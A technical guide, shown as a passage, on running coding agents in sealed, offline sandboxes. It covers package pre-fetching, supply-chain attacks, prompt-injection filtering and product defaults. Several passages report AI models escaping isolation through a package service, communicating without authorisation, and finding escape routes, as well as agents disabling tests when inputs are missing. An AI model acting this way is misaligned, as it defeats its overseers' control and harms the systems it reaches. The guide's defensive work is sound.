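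Sealing probably has little downside for work that stays within one repository, and more for work that needs specialist knowledge. A team that seals agent runs on scientific software will likely spend more effort choosing which documents to pre-fetch.

### What sealing costs

The operator first has to build an environment in which the project runs without downloading anything, which is hard for old versions of software. Chen and colleagues used an agent to install missing packages, compilers and system libraries, then ran the relevant tests five times to remove unstable ones. This stage cut about 3,000 candidate tasks involving other repositories to about 800, and about 7,000 migration candidates to about 1,000. Such losses are more typical of recreating an old environment that nobody saved. A team preparing its current code has a far easier job, particularly if an automated system already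 builds and tests it every day.

Giving every task its own environment can take a lot of storage. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the environments for SWE-bench Verified at 257 GB and those for SWE-Gym, a larger collection of tasks, at 6 TB. The agents in that paper shared one 1.1 GB image and installed packages as they worked. A company with a few repositories can share most files between bundles, so its storage per task will usually be nearer the low end, but it has to keep old bundles for as long as it wants to repeat or investigate their runs.

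Inputs also go stale. If the operator rebuilds a bundle every two weeks, its contents are a week old on average. That hardly matters for a rename, but a security update could install a version that the maintainers have since replaced, so the operator should refresh the bundle just before a security run.

Some runs will fail because an input is missing, and the missing item may belong to the harness. OpenCode, one of the harnesses Liu and Han tested, downloads its search program on first use, so two of its tools fail offline. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one Qwen model on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger task set, its score relative to Claude Code's fell by about two points with that model and rose by about two with another. Most of these differences are within the noise. A missing input doesn't necessarily stop a run. In this case, the agent can search files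 through the shell instead, but it may work less well, and the operator may blame the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works along with practitioner records and concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Operators should therefore count runs with missing inputs separately from runs where the agent had every input and still failed.

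A leak can also waste runs if the operator discovers it late. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* discarded all five blocks of runs in which an agent had tried the forgotten search tool, including the runs in those blocks where no agent tried it. The team lacked the resources to repeat the full experiment.

The largest cost is probably engineering time. Someone has to write the script that builds the bundle, set up the sandbox, investigate failures and keep it all working as the project changes. The time needed varies so much between teams that an operator should record the hours spent on the first task type and use them to estimate the next.

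### A break-even calculation

Sealing pays off when a sealed run costs less than the losses and extra review it avoids. Let C be the cost of preparing a task type and n the number of runs that share it. Each sealed run also costs u for refreshing and storing the bundle. A share m of runs fails because of missing inputs, and each of those costs r to repeat. In an open run, q is the probability of a harmful incident, D is the loss it causes, and v is the cost of the extra time a reviewer spends checking what the agent brought in from outside. Sealing is cheaper if

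C/n + u + m × r < q × D + v

and the break-even number of runs is

n = C / (q × D + v − u − m × r)

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Preparation takes 60 hours at $100 an hour, so C is $6,000. Refreshing and storage cost $1 a run. Missing inputs spoil 5% of runs, roughly the upper bound after a pilot of 60 runs with none spoiled. Repeating a run costs $20, so reruns add an average of $1 a run. One open run in 10,000 causes a $50,000 loss, for an expected loss of $5 per run. Each open run also needs six minutes of extra review, which costs $10. Each sealed run therefore saves $15 and costs $2, so the operator recovers the $6,000 after 462 runs, or about five months at 20 runs a week.

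| Illustrative case | Saved per run | Added cost per run | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $15 | $2 | 462 |
| Missing inputs spoil 20% of runs | $15 | $5 | 600 |
| Success rate falls by 2 points, and each failure costs $100 to finish by hand | $15 | $4 | 546 |
| Open runs need no extra review | $5 | $2 | 2,000 |
| An incident happens once in 1,000 open runs | $60 | $2 | 104 |

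The result depends far more on the incident rate and review time than on missing inputs. Operators know least about the incident rate, since Anthropic's reports give none for ordinary coding. If open runs need no extra review and incidents happen once in 100,000 runs, the expected saving is 50 cents against $2 in added costs, so sealing does not pay for itself.

Two things could change that conclusion. If a company might not survive the loss of its source code or customer data, an average over many runs is the wrong way to decide. Preparation also takes less work for the second task type, which can reuse the sandbox and much of the bundle from the first.

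### The case for open runs

Some tasks need inputs that nobody would have thought to list. Cheng and colleagues asked models to predict the properties of molecules from their chemical names. One model installed a standard chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. It then installed Java and a library called OPSIN to convert the names into molecular structures. An operator could have supplied OPSIN, but only after knowing that the standard package would fail. In these experiments, which did not involve coding tasks, strong models used outside resources in 18.4% of their steps on chemistry and 6.2% overall.

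Open runs also start sooner and can use current information. A one-off script that uses public code doesn't justify 60 hours of preparation. If the environment contains no private data, there is little to steal, and the main remaining dangers are a harmful change to the code and an unwanted action on someone else's website. Good review can reduce the risk of a harmful code change. Liu and colleagues, who sealed their benchmark to stop copying, still say that internet access can be valuable for documentation agents in ordinary use.

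The low rate of web use in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* supports arguments both for and against sealing. Agents that seldom use the web lose little when sealed, but they also encounter fewer hostile pages when the network is open. I think sealing is most justified for frequent, routine tasks on private code, where preparation takes little work per run and a leak would do serious harm. For exploratory work on public code, an open run in a disposable machine is often the better choice.

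### Partly open runs

Several compromises between a sealed run and an open one are possible, and they differ in which of the four guarantees they weaken. In all of them, a hosted model's provider still sees whatever the harness sends to the model.

| Arrangement | Private data stays inside | No new untrusted text or code | No outside effects | Complete record of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
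| Allowlist of public sites | No | No | Not on the listed sites | Only if a proxy saves every response |
| Stored web pages on the operator's server | Yes | Yes, but few people will have read them | Yes | Yes, if the operator keeps the pages and search index |
| Approval of single requests | Depends on the approver | No | Depends on the approver | Only if a proxy saves every response |
| Second sealed run after a request for more input | Yes, if someone checks the request | Yes, during each run | Yes | Yes |

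An allowlist is the easiest option to set up but seals the run the least, because the operator can't control what the listed sites serve or accept.

Stored pages keep much more. Cole and colleagues let their agents search and read web pages from a snapshot dated 1 October 2026, but didn't let them download packages, code, data or models. An operator could do the same for a library's documentation and discussion forum. The snapshot must be on a server inside the seal, because search queries sent to an outside company can carry private data. The operator also needs to freeze the search program. Cole and colleagues point out that their snapshot doesn't control search rankings, so the same query could return different pages later. A large snapshot may well also contain hostile instructions.

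Approving requests one at a time lets a person stop an obviously strange upload. But the approver usually sees the address and not the page behind it, so hostile text can still get in. Private data can also be hard to recognise in a long address. Approval works best when requests are rare, because someone who has approved 50 harmless ones in a morning is unlikely to study the next one carefully.

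A second sealed run preserves the most benefits of sealing. If the agent needs something that isn't in the bundle, it stops and writes a request, such as the name and version of a package. The operator fetches the item in a new preparation phase, adds it to the bundle and starts again. This adds a delay and another run, which is acceptable if the pilot showed that misses are uncommon.

The request needs checking because it is an output of the run. A prompt injection in the bundle could make the agent ask for a malicious package, or for a web address containing part of the source code. A script that automatically fetched that address would send the code to the attacker, even though the agent had no network connection. It is safer to accept only package names and versions that exist in a known registry, and to have a person review everything else.

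## Preparing the inputs before the run

In the preparation phase, the operator fixes the commit, resolves package versions, downloads packages and tools, collects documents and issue text, hashes everything, writes the list of declared inputs, and then removes credentials. Ordinary scripts can do all of this without a language model. But the network is open throughout, so a malicious package can do damage before the operator seals anything.

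### Fixing the commit and the package versions

The bundle should identify a commit by its hash, not a branch name. The operator also has to fetch anything the repository merely points to, such as large files that Git stores on a separate server and nested repositories.

Copying a repository's full commit history is often a mistake. A deleted password is still in the old commits, and if the operator is testing an agent on an already solved task, later commits contain the answer. The harness in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* pruned later commits for this reason and removed the repository's links to its remote copies.

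An up-to-date lockfile already fixes a project's package versions. Without one, the package manager, the program that installs packages, has to choose them. Most projects accept a range of versions, and the package manager usually takes the newest one that fits, so its choice depends on the date. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists settings that exclude everything published after a given moment: `--uploaded-prior-to` in pip and `--exclude-newer` in uv for Python, and `--before` in npm for JavaScript. With an absolute date, the same command should choose the same versions six months later, unless someone has withdrawn one. The JavaScript tools pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno accept only a relative period, such as seven days, so the cutoff changes each day. With those tools, the operator should resolve the versions once and keep the lockfile.

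### Installing packages offline

Package managers normally download and install packages in one step. For a sealed run, the operator downloads them with the network on, then installs them with it off. The commands below do this in three ecosystems.

| Ecosystem | Network on | Network off |
|---|---|---|
| Python (pip) | `pip download --only-binary :all: --require-hashes -r requirements.txt -d wheels` | `pip install --no-index --find-links wheels --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` |
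| JavaScript (npm) | `npm ci --ignore-scripts --cache ./npm-cache` | `npm ci --offline --cache ./npm-cache` |
| Rust (Cargo) | `cargo vendor --locked` | `cargo build --frozen` |

For Python, `requirements.txt` has to list every package, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a hash. The first command saves ready-built packages, called wheels, in a folder. In the second, `--no-index` stops pip from contacting the public registry and `--find-links` points it to the folder. Many wheels work with only one operating system, processor type and Python version. An operator who downloads them on a Mac for a Linux sandbox will get the wrong files, so it is best to download them in the system image the agent will use.

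The first npm command fills a local cache with the packages in the lockfile. The second reads from that cache and stops with an error if a package is missing. Cargo instead copies the source code of every dependency into the project and prints a few lines of configuration that make later builds use those copies. Its `--frozen` option forbids network access and changes to the lockfile.

A lockfile doesn't cover everything a project downloads. A browser-testing library may fetch a browser the first time it runs, much as OpenCode fetched its search program. The operator can find these downloads by building the project and running its tests offline before any agent starts. Finding a missing file this way wastes a few minutes instead of an agent run.

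### Code that runs while the network is open

Many packages include an install script, which the package manager runs during installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile code for the user's machine. A malicious script runs with the user's privileges and, in a normal installation, has unrestricted network access.

npm used to run install scripts automatically. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 runs them only if the project explicitly allows it. It also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user permits them. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains the danger of Git dependencies. They can include a settings file that makes npm run a program of the attacker's choice in place of Git, even if the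 user has disabled install scripts. On older versions, the operator has to set `--ignore-scripts` and `--allow-git=none` by hand.

Similarly, when Python's pip downloads a package as source code, it may run the package's build code to find its dependencies. The `--only-binary` option in the table prevents this by refusing source packages. If a project needs an install script or a source package, the operator can fetch the files first and run the script or build code during the offline trial.

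Malicious code can also run when a program imports the package. On 14 July 2026, an attacker compromised AsyncAPI, a set of npm packages for describing and generating software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) traces the attack to a pull request that exploited an unsafe automated workflow in one of the project's repositories. The attacker could then push code as the project's bot, and the project's own release process published five malicious versions of four packages within about 90 minutes. None had an install script. Importing one started a hidden process that downloaded a second program, which took commands from the attacker's server. Microsoft saw the first download of one of these versions 19 minutes after its release.

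An operator who built a bundle that morning could easily have included one of the malicious versions, and disabling install scripts would not have helped. Running the project's tests with the network on would then have imported the package and could have given the attacker control of the preparation machine. In an offline trial, the hidden process would have started but could not have downloaded the second program. This is a good reason to run downloaded code for the first time with the network off. Malware that needs no further download could still tamper with files in the trial environment, so the operator should discard that environment and build the agent's sandbox from the stored files.

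### Waiting before using a new release

A waiting period keeps new releases out of the bundle until other people have had time to examine them. *Package managers need to cool down* cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which left attackers a window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and argues that a delay could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a dependency update.

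These samples probably make waiting look better than it is, because they contain only attacks that somebody discovered. GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. A delay should still help even if everyone waits and nobody is using a new release at first, because automated scanners and security researchers examine packages without waiting for users to install them.

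A seven-day delay is reasonable for routine work. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. The projects were popular early adopters, so this is evidence of common practice, not of what works best. Security fixes normally shouldn't wait, since attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. Dependabot exempts security updates from the delay, and an operator who does the same should have someone read the changed code before it goes into the bundle.

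A delay in Dependabot doesn't protect a script that calls the package manager directly. According to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, recent versions of pnpm and Yarn wait one day by default, while npm waits only if the user configures it to. The delay must also cover indirect dependencies. Renovate's *Minimum release age* describes how Renovate, another update tool, covers them by passing npm a cut-off date whenever it writes a lockfile. An operator's script can likewise pass a date seven days in the past and store that date with the bundle.

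The publication dates in the result are worth checking to confirm that any configured delay worked. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose four-day delay did nothing because its settings used `default` instead of `default-days`.

### Keeping credentials away from downloaded code

The scripts that fetch private code and packages need access tokens, but each token can be read-only, expire within an hour, and be available only to the command that needs it. Downloaded code should run in a separate environment that has never held any tokens.

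The AsyncAPI malware included a module for stealing credentials, which was switched off in the version Microsoft analysed. The module could search for more than 100 environment variables, including API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, and for files containing SSH keys, cloud passwords and npm tokens. If an operator exports a model provider's key at the top of the preparation script, every program the script starts can read it.

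Credentials can also enter the bundle inside legitimate files. npm's settings file, `.npmrc`, often contains a registry token. Microsoft notes that GitHub's standard checkout step leaves its credentials in the repository's local Git configuration until the job ends. A script that copies the whole repository folder during the job could therefore give the agent a working token.

### Fetching documents with ordinary scripts

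Issue text, release notes and documentation pages can go into the bundle in the same way as packages. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub's automation service, has a documented pattern for this called *DeterministicOps*. Ordinary commands collect the data and save it as files, then the agent starts and reads them.

The main example is a workflow that writes release highlights. When someone tags a new version, the workflow runs two commands. One saves the release's name, tag and description to `release.json`. The other saves the number, title and labels of up to 100 merged pull requests to `prs.json`. Both commands use a GitHub token that the workflow provides to this step. The agent then sorts the pull requests into categories and writes a summary, and a separate job adds the summary to the top of the release notes.

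The agent doesn't have to search GitHub for the pull requests, so the operator knows which ones it saw. Hermetic's *AI Policy*, written for a Python tool that blocks network access and other functions, recommends this approach in general, giving the agent the document or database row it needs instead of the ability to fetch it. This alone doesn't seal a run, because the agent can still fetch more if its sandbox has a network connection.

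A fetching script can also collect the wrong data. The second command in the example doesn't check which release each pull request belongs to, so most of the 100 could be old after a small release, and some could be missing after a very large one. The agent couldn't reliably notice either problem, because `prs.json` contains no merge dates. A better script would select the pull requests merged since the previous tag and stop if the result hit the limit.

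GitHub also shows how to cache the data to avoid repeated requests, but the sample script reuses any stored list without checking its age. For a hermetic run, this is acceptable only if the operator records when the script fetched the list and sets a maximum age. The workflow uploads everything in the agent's data folder when the job runs, so large package environments should be stored elsewhere.

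### Choosing which text to trust

The fetched text may contain a prompt injection, which a hash check cannot detect. Operators can either inspect each item's content or select items by who wrote and vetted them.

GitHub Agentic Workflows adds the latter method, called integrity filtering, to the content filters that coding agents already have. The operator sets a minimum trust level, and the filter removes everything below it before the agent can read it. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the highest level, "merged", covers commits on the main branch and pull requests that maintainers have merged. The next level, "approved", covers content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories. Text from other contributors is "unapproved", text from newcomers with no history is "none", and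 content from users whom the maintainers have banned is "blocked".

One component assigns the labels, based on facts such as the author's relationship to the repository. Another compares them with the agent's minimum without looking at the text. If A is the set of labels the agent requires and B is the set attached to an item, the agent may read the item only if

A ⊆ B

Maintainers can change an item's level. They can raise a stranger's bug report to "approved" with a label or a thumbs-up, though a thumbs-down overrides either one. Nothing can raise the level of text from a blocked user.

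A content filter is weaker than an integrity filter because, as Willison noted, an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version passes. The attacker can also split the instruction between the title and the body, and making the filter stricter removes more legitimate text. Rewording doesn't help against an integrity filter. The attacker has to take over a trusted account or persuade a maintainer to approve the text, which is possible but usually harder. GitHub Next says the filter would still treat malicious comments from a maintainer's compromised account as trusted.

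Two other gaps matter for a bundle. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so a company that automatically copies customers' emails into private issues would give strangers' text a high trust level. Dependabot is also on the built-in list of trusted bots, but its pull requests typically contain outside text, because they quote release notes written by the package's developers.

The right minimum depends on the task. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for refactoring, which needs only reviewed code. A bug fix often starts with a stranger's report, which a strict filter would remove even though the agent needs it. A maintainer can read and approve the report, or leave it out and write a short description of the bug instead. The maintainer should review the copy stored in the bundle, because the issue's author can edit the original after approval. In a sealed run, the operator can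 apply these rules once, in the fetching script, instead of filtering each request the agent makes.

### How much context to include

An extra document adds little overhead on disk, where the agent can ignore it, but more in the prompt, which the model has to process at every turn. Any document from outside may also carry a prompt injection. A sensible default is to put the task and a few project rules in the prompt, and keep the documentation for the installed versions in a folder the agent can search. The dependency update example covers the choice between a raw changelog and a distilled one.

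General project guidance probably won't change success much, because *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found no measurable change in correctness. The July 2026 ablation study compared agents working with no guidance, with the project's instruction file in the prompt, and with a set of guidance pages they could open when needed. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python repositories, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. Each agent ran each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 evaluated runs.

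| Guidance | Claude Code passes | Codex passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Full file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Pages to open when needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The differences are small and go in opposite directions for the two agents. For two of the repositories, the guidance pages contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the instruction file, and the extra material didn't measurably help either. But the experiment was small. In the study's own simulations, it detected a true 30-percentage-point difference only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

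The files in this experiment contained general advice, so the result provides little evidence about task-specific inputs, such as the migration guide for a library the agent has to upgrade, and none about packages the code needs to run.

The instruction file for the `opshin` repository warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without guidance, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the separate pages. Its runs were also about a quarter shorter with guidance. These results come from a handful of tasks and could be chance, but a warning about slow tests may be worth including because it takes only one line. A sealed run could use a similar line listing the packages and documents in the bundle and stating that there is no network, so the agent doesn't waste time trying to download things.

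### Hashing the files and writing the list

Once the files are in place, the operator computes a hash for each one and writes the list of declared inputs. For a bug fix in a Python project, the list might contain the following entries, with the hashes shortened:

```
repository     shop-api, commit 4f1c92...
packages       requirements.txt, 84 wheels, one SHA-256 hash each
cut-off date   2026-11-26 00:00 UTC
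system image   sha256:b07e31...
bug report     issue-812.md, sha256:91aa0c..., saved 2026-12-03 09:14 UTC
approved by    a named maintainer, 2026-12-03 09:40 UTC
documents      docs/, 31 files, one SHA-256 hash each
instructions   task.md, sha256:c2d87f...
harness        version 2.4.1, sha256:6be410...
model          provider's version name and settings (no hash available)
```

The operator then hashes the list itself. The list contains the hash of every stored file, so changing any file would require a new list with a different hash. The list's hash therefore identifies the whole bundle. Before a run starts, a script can recompute all the hashes and stop if any differs.

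Checking a file's hash detects a replacement only if it happened after the operator recorded the hash. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reports that a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the released program files of a cloud company's command-line tool with ones that steal secrets. Anyone who had recorded the original hashes would have seen a mismatch. But someone who first downloaded the tool after the swap would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later check would have passed.

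Registries can supply provenance, a signed statement of which repository, commit and workflow produced a package. The malicious AsyncAPI packages had valid provenance that correctly named the project's repositories and workflows, but the attacker had written the code in the commits. So an operator still needs the waiting period and, for packages with few users, some review of the code.

The harness and its packages need the same care. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to call language models. If a harness loads a compromised library outside the sandbox, the malicious code also runs outside the sandbox.

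The last step is to remove credentials. The operator deletes tokens from the preparation machine's environment and settings, revokes the temporary ones, and scans the bundle for anything that looks like a key. If the scan finds one in a stored file, the operator must remove it, hash the files again and update the list. Starting the sandbox on a fresh machine that receives only the bundle is better still, because any forgotten environment variable stays on the preparation machine.

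### When an input is missing

Even with careful preparation, some bundles will lack something the agent needs. The agent should then stop and report what is missing, because a workaround can look like a finished job. Suppose a bug fix needs a date-parsing package that the operator forgot. An agent that continues might write its own parser, which passes the tests but leaves the maintainers with 200 lines of code they didn't want. It might also guess at the package's functions from memory or disable the tests that import it.

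An agent that has no permitted way to finish may also look for a forbidden one. In an August 2026 report on an incident during its evaluations, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 evaluation tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised communication. The tasks were hacking exercises, so this is indirect evidence about a coding agent with a missing package, but it still supports giving an agent a way to report that it can't finish.

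When an input is missing, the agent can be instructed to write a request for a second sealed run and then end the current one. The request should include the error message and the step that needs the missing input. The harness should accept this as a proper outcome, because the rule has no effect if the harness prompts the agent to try harder. The rule should apply only if the task can't be done properly with the declared inputs, since an agent that stops for every missing optional tool will rarely finish anything.

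The operator shouldn't rely on the agent's report alone. The harness can detect failed installations and refused connections, and flag a run for inspection if the agent reports success after one of them. Preparation scripts should also check for failures. If a documentation server returns an error page and the script saves it as the migration guide, the file will still have a valid hash, and the agent will start work without the guide.

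## Sealing the run and testing the seal

Once the bundle is ready, the operator has to make sure the agent can reach only the bundle and the model. The operating system, the virtual machine and the network have to enforce this, because an agent can ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt.

### Prompts and approvals

A prompt that forbids network use can discourage an agent from using the network but can't prevent it. A prompt injection may override it, or the agent may decide that finishing the task matters more. The prompt can also be wrong, as in Anthropic's four incidents, where the instructions described a simulation without internet access.

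Asking a person to approve each action works little better. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls it slow and says people soon approve everything without thinking. Claude Code and Codex can now use a model to judge risky actions instead. Willison says these checks appear to work well, but they still depend on the model judging each action correctly.

In a sealed run, a blocked action should fail without an approval prompt. Codex does this with `--ask-for-approval never` and `--sandbox workspace-write`. Because `--ask-for-approval never` works with every sandbox mode, combining it with `danger-full-access` leaves neither a sandbox nor a prompt. Claude Code can ask to rerun a command outside its sandbox, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a strict mode that turns this off.

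### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

The lightest form of enforcement is a set of operating-system rules on each process. For Codex, OpenAI uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which restricts the files and network a process can see, and seccomp, which blocks selected system calls. Every process that a command starts inherits these limits, so an agent can't get around a network block by using a Python script instead of `curl`.

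These rules restrict only what the operator lists. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working folder and a few others, but they can read most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

With a container, the operator chooses what the agent can reach instead of listing what to forbid, though the container still shares the host's kernel. Operators also expose the host by accident. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent gets full access to the host environment if its container is given the host's Docker socket, the connection programs use to control Docker.

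A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. To reach the host, an attacker has to break the program that runs the virtual machine. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers this stronger than a container, but says the comparison with Seatbelt is harder to settle because it depends on which attacks the operator expects. Docker's own product for agents runs them in microVMs and gives them administrator rights there, since the virtual machine isolates them from the host.

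Even a good virtual machine has convenience features that connect it to the host. If the operator shares a project folder with Docker's microVM in the ordinary way, the agent's edits reach the host immediately, and they can include Git hooks, which run when the developer commits and don't appear in `git diff`. Docker's clone mode prevents such edits, but the agent can still read everything in the folder, including untracked files that contain passwords. The sandbox can also write to the host's clipboard and, by default, use the host's SSH agent to log in to other machines. For a hermetic run, it is better to copy the bundle into a sandbox with no shared folder and turn SSH forwarding off.

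### A network with no outward route

Prasakis distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with other machines. A microVM with an ordinary internet connection protects the developer's laptop, but not the source code inside the microVM or the websites the agent might act on.

The simplest closed network has one connection, to a program that forwards requests to the model. A filtered network is harder to get right because each kind of traffic needs its own rule. Docker sends TCP connections, which carry most web traffic, through a proxy that checks the destination. It turns off UDP by default, blocks ICMP (the protocol behind `ping`) and applies the same policy to name lookups.

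An attacker can also change the address a domain name points to after the filter has checked it. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends extra lower-level controls when hostile name servers are a concern. A sandbox with no outbound route doesn't need to look up outside names.

### The model connection

If the agent uses a hosted model, the sandbox still needs one outside connection, to reach the model. The safest way to provide it is a proxy outside the sandbox that holds the provider's key and forwards only model calls. Docker's proxy adds the key after a request leaves the microVM, so programs inside can't read the key.

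Those programs can still use the key even if it's hidden from them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for Agentic Workflows warns against relying on the model proxy to tell the agent apart from other code in the container. A malicious package could therefore spend the operator's budget or send private code to the provider.

The risk is greater if the sandbox allows all traffic to the provider's domain. A malicious program could then use a key for the attacker's own account with the same provider to upload files to that account. To prevent this, the proxy should replace any key it receives with the operator's and refuse every address except the one for model calls. It should also reject requests that switch on tools run by the provider, and keep a copy of every request and reply.

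The operator also has to decide where the harness runs. If it runs inside the sandbox, everything it starts is sealed too, including hooks and tool servers. But GitHub says many coding agents rely on full access to the host and break in a plain container, so it offers a looser mode that gives the agent read and write access to the host's home folder. That is too much access for a hermetic run, unless the host is a disposable machine that holds only the bundle.

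For three prototypes, Willison instead ran the harness on the user's computer as usual and had it send its commands to a separate Linux sandbox that has no network by default. The agent can't tamper with its own harness, the boundary is easier to audit, and the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model.

The harness keeps the user's ordinary access to files and the internet, so the agent can escape the sandbox through any tool that bypasses it. Willison's example for Pi, a small harness, includes an option that turns off Pi's built-in tools. Claude Code has more to turn off because both its web tools and its file tools work outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends setting network rules for tool servers according to where each connection runs.

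A large off-the-shelf harness is probably safer to run inside the sandbox, because any tool the operator overlooks will fail to connect. Running outside the sandbox suits a small harness whose tools the operator can check one by one.

Using a local model removes the need for an outside model provider. The November 2026 study *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* did this, and its agents could reach only a model server and an execution server. The container's system files were read-only, and agents could write only to the task folder and two temporary folders of limited size. The team added these limits after a small model got stuck in a loop and filled the disk.

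Both servers need as much care as the sandbox. The execution server runs files that an agent wrote, so the operator has to seal it as well. The best local models in the study, with 27 billion parameters or more, succeeded in 21 of 30 runs on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory. The study used only ten tasks, all about reproducing security flaws, so the results are weak evidence of how well a local model would fix a company's bugs.

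### Search on the provider's servers

A search tool run by the model provider violates the inward half of the definition even if the sandbox has no network, because the results come back over the permitted model connection. In the definition's notation, W affects Y even though I and M are fixed.

Codex searches a stored index by default, which reduces the risk from hostile live content. But the operator can't hash the index, so cached search doesn't meet the definition of hermetic execution either.

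The default can also change when the operator changes another setting. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside Docker, in which case OpenAI advises configuring the container as the boundary and running Codex with full access. Full access changes the web search default from cached to live, so an operator who follows this advice also has to set `web_search = "disabled"`. In Claude Code, the operator has to block the web tools with permission rules.

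### Product defaults in December 2026

The table compares the defaults in the companies' own documentation as of early December 2026.

| Product | Network while the agent works | Credentials within the agent's reach | Needed for a sealed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off | Environment variables, but not configured secrets | Leave the network off and pin the packages |
| Codex on the user's machine | Off for commands, cached web search on | Most files on the machine | Disable search and use a clean machine |
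| Claude Code cloud | Package registries and other listed sites | Environment variables, but not network secrets | Set the network to "None" and deal with the remaining routes |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Open, because the sandbox is off | Most files and environment variables | Run the whole harness in a separate sandbox |
| Cursor cloud agents | Operator can restrict it | Secrets, as environment variables | Restrict the network and remove the secrets |
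| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Allowlist | Model key may stay in a proxy, access to GitHub is read-only | Cut the allowlist and remove live data tools |

Codex cloud comes closest to a hermetic run. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, setup scripts can use the network and secrets, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain, so a token should be stored as a secret. Codex also reuses a prepared container for up to 12 hours. Unless a lockfile fixes package versions, a run in a reused container can have different versions from a run in a new container on the same day.

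Claude Code's cloud environments are harder to seal. The default allowlist includes GitHub and every subdomain of `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage. Choosing "None" blocks access to both, but it also stops the setup script from installing packages, because the same setting applies to setup and the agent's run. An operator could get around this by storing the packages in the repository.

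Even with the "None" setting, Anthropic routes GitHub traffic through a separate proxy, so the agent can still read issues, post comments and push to branches of the attached repositories, unless GitHub's branch rules forbid the push. It can also reach connected apps and any site for which the operator has stored a network secret. The session therefore isn't hermetic, because data can still enter and leave it. Anthropic keeps prepared environments for about a week, so their packages may be older than the operator expects.

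Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* has the opposite aim of giving the agent the same secrets and network access as a developer. It even suggests storing the secret that generates two-factor login codes. If a new build of the environment fails, agents keep starting from the last build that worked, so an operator who has just updated a package should check which build the agent used.

GitHub Agentic Workflows sends the agent's web traffic through a firewall and holds back changes to GitHub until after the run. GitHub says the design relies on the kernel, the container software and three privileged components, among other things, and does not cover covert channels. An agent can still read current issues through GitHub's tool server, so the operator should remove that tool and supply the issues as files.

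These defaults matter because many people don't change them. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, though he recruited respondents from his own network and two communities, so the true figure could be quite different. Defaults also change. Claude Code environments saved as "Trusted" or "Custom" now open under the name "Limited", so it is worth saving the settings and the date with the bundle.

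### Live package mirrors

A package mirror that downloads from the public registry on request does not count as pre-fetching, because it contacts the internet on the agent's behalf even though the sandbox contacts only an internal server. A request for the newest version of a package can return something different each day, and the package name in a request can carry information out of the sandbox. Many runs often share one mirror, so an agent that can write to it could leave files for an agent in another run.

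In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got past the controls partly through an internally hosted package service that had its own internet access.

OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

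A released coding agent that is updating a library is much less likely to attack a package server than the research models OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. But the operator can easily guard against such an attack by putting the packages in a read-only folder, or on a server that has no outside connection and accepts no uploads. Each run should have its own copy.

### Testing the seal

To test the seal, the operator tries forbidden actions from inside the sandbox and checks from outside that they failed. This requires a small web server and a domain that the operator controls. The addresses below are placeholders.

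```
curl -m 5 https://seal.example.com/run-0412
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' https://seal.example.com/run-0412
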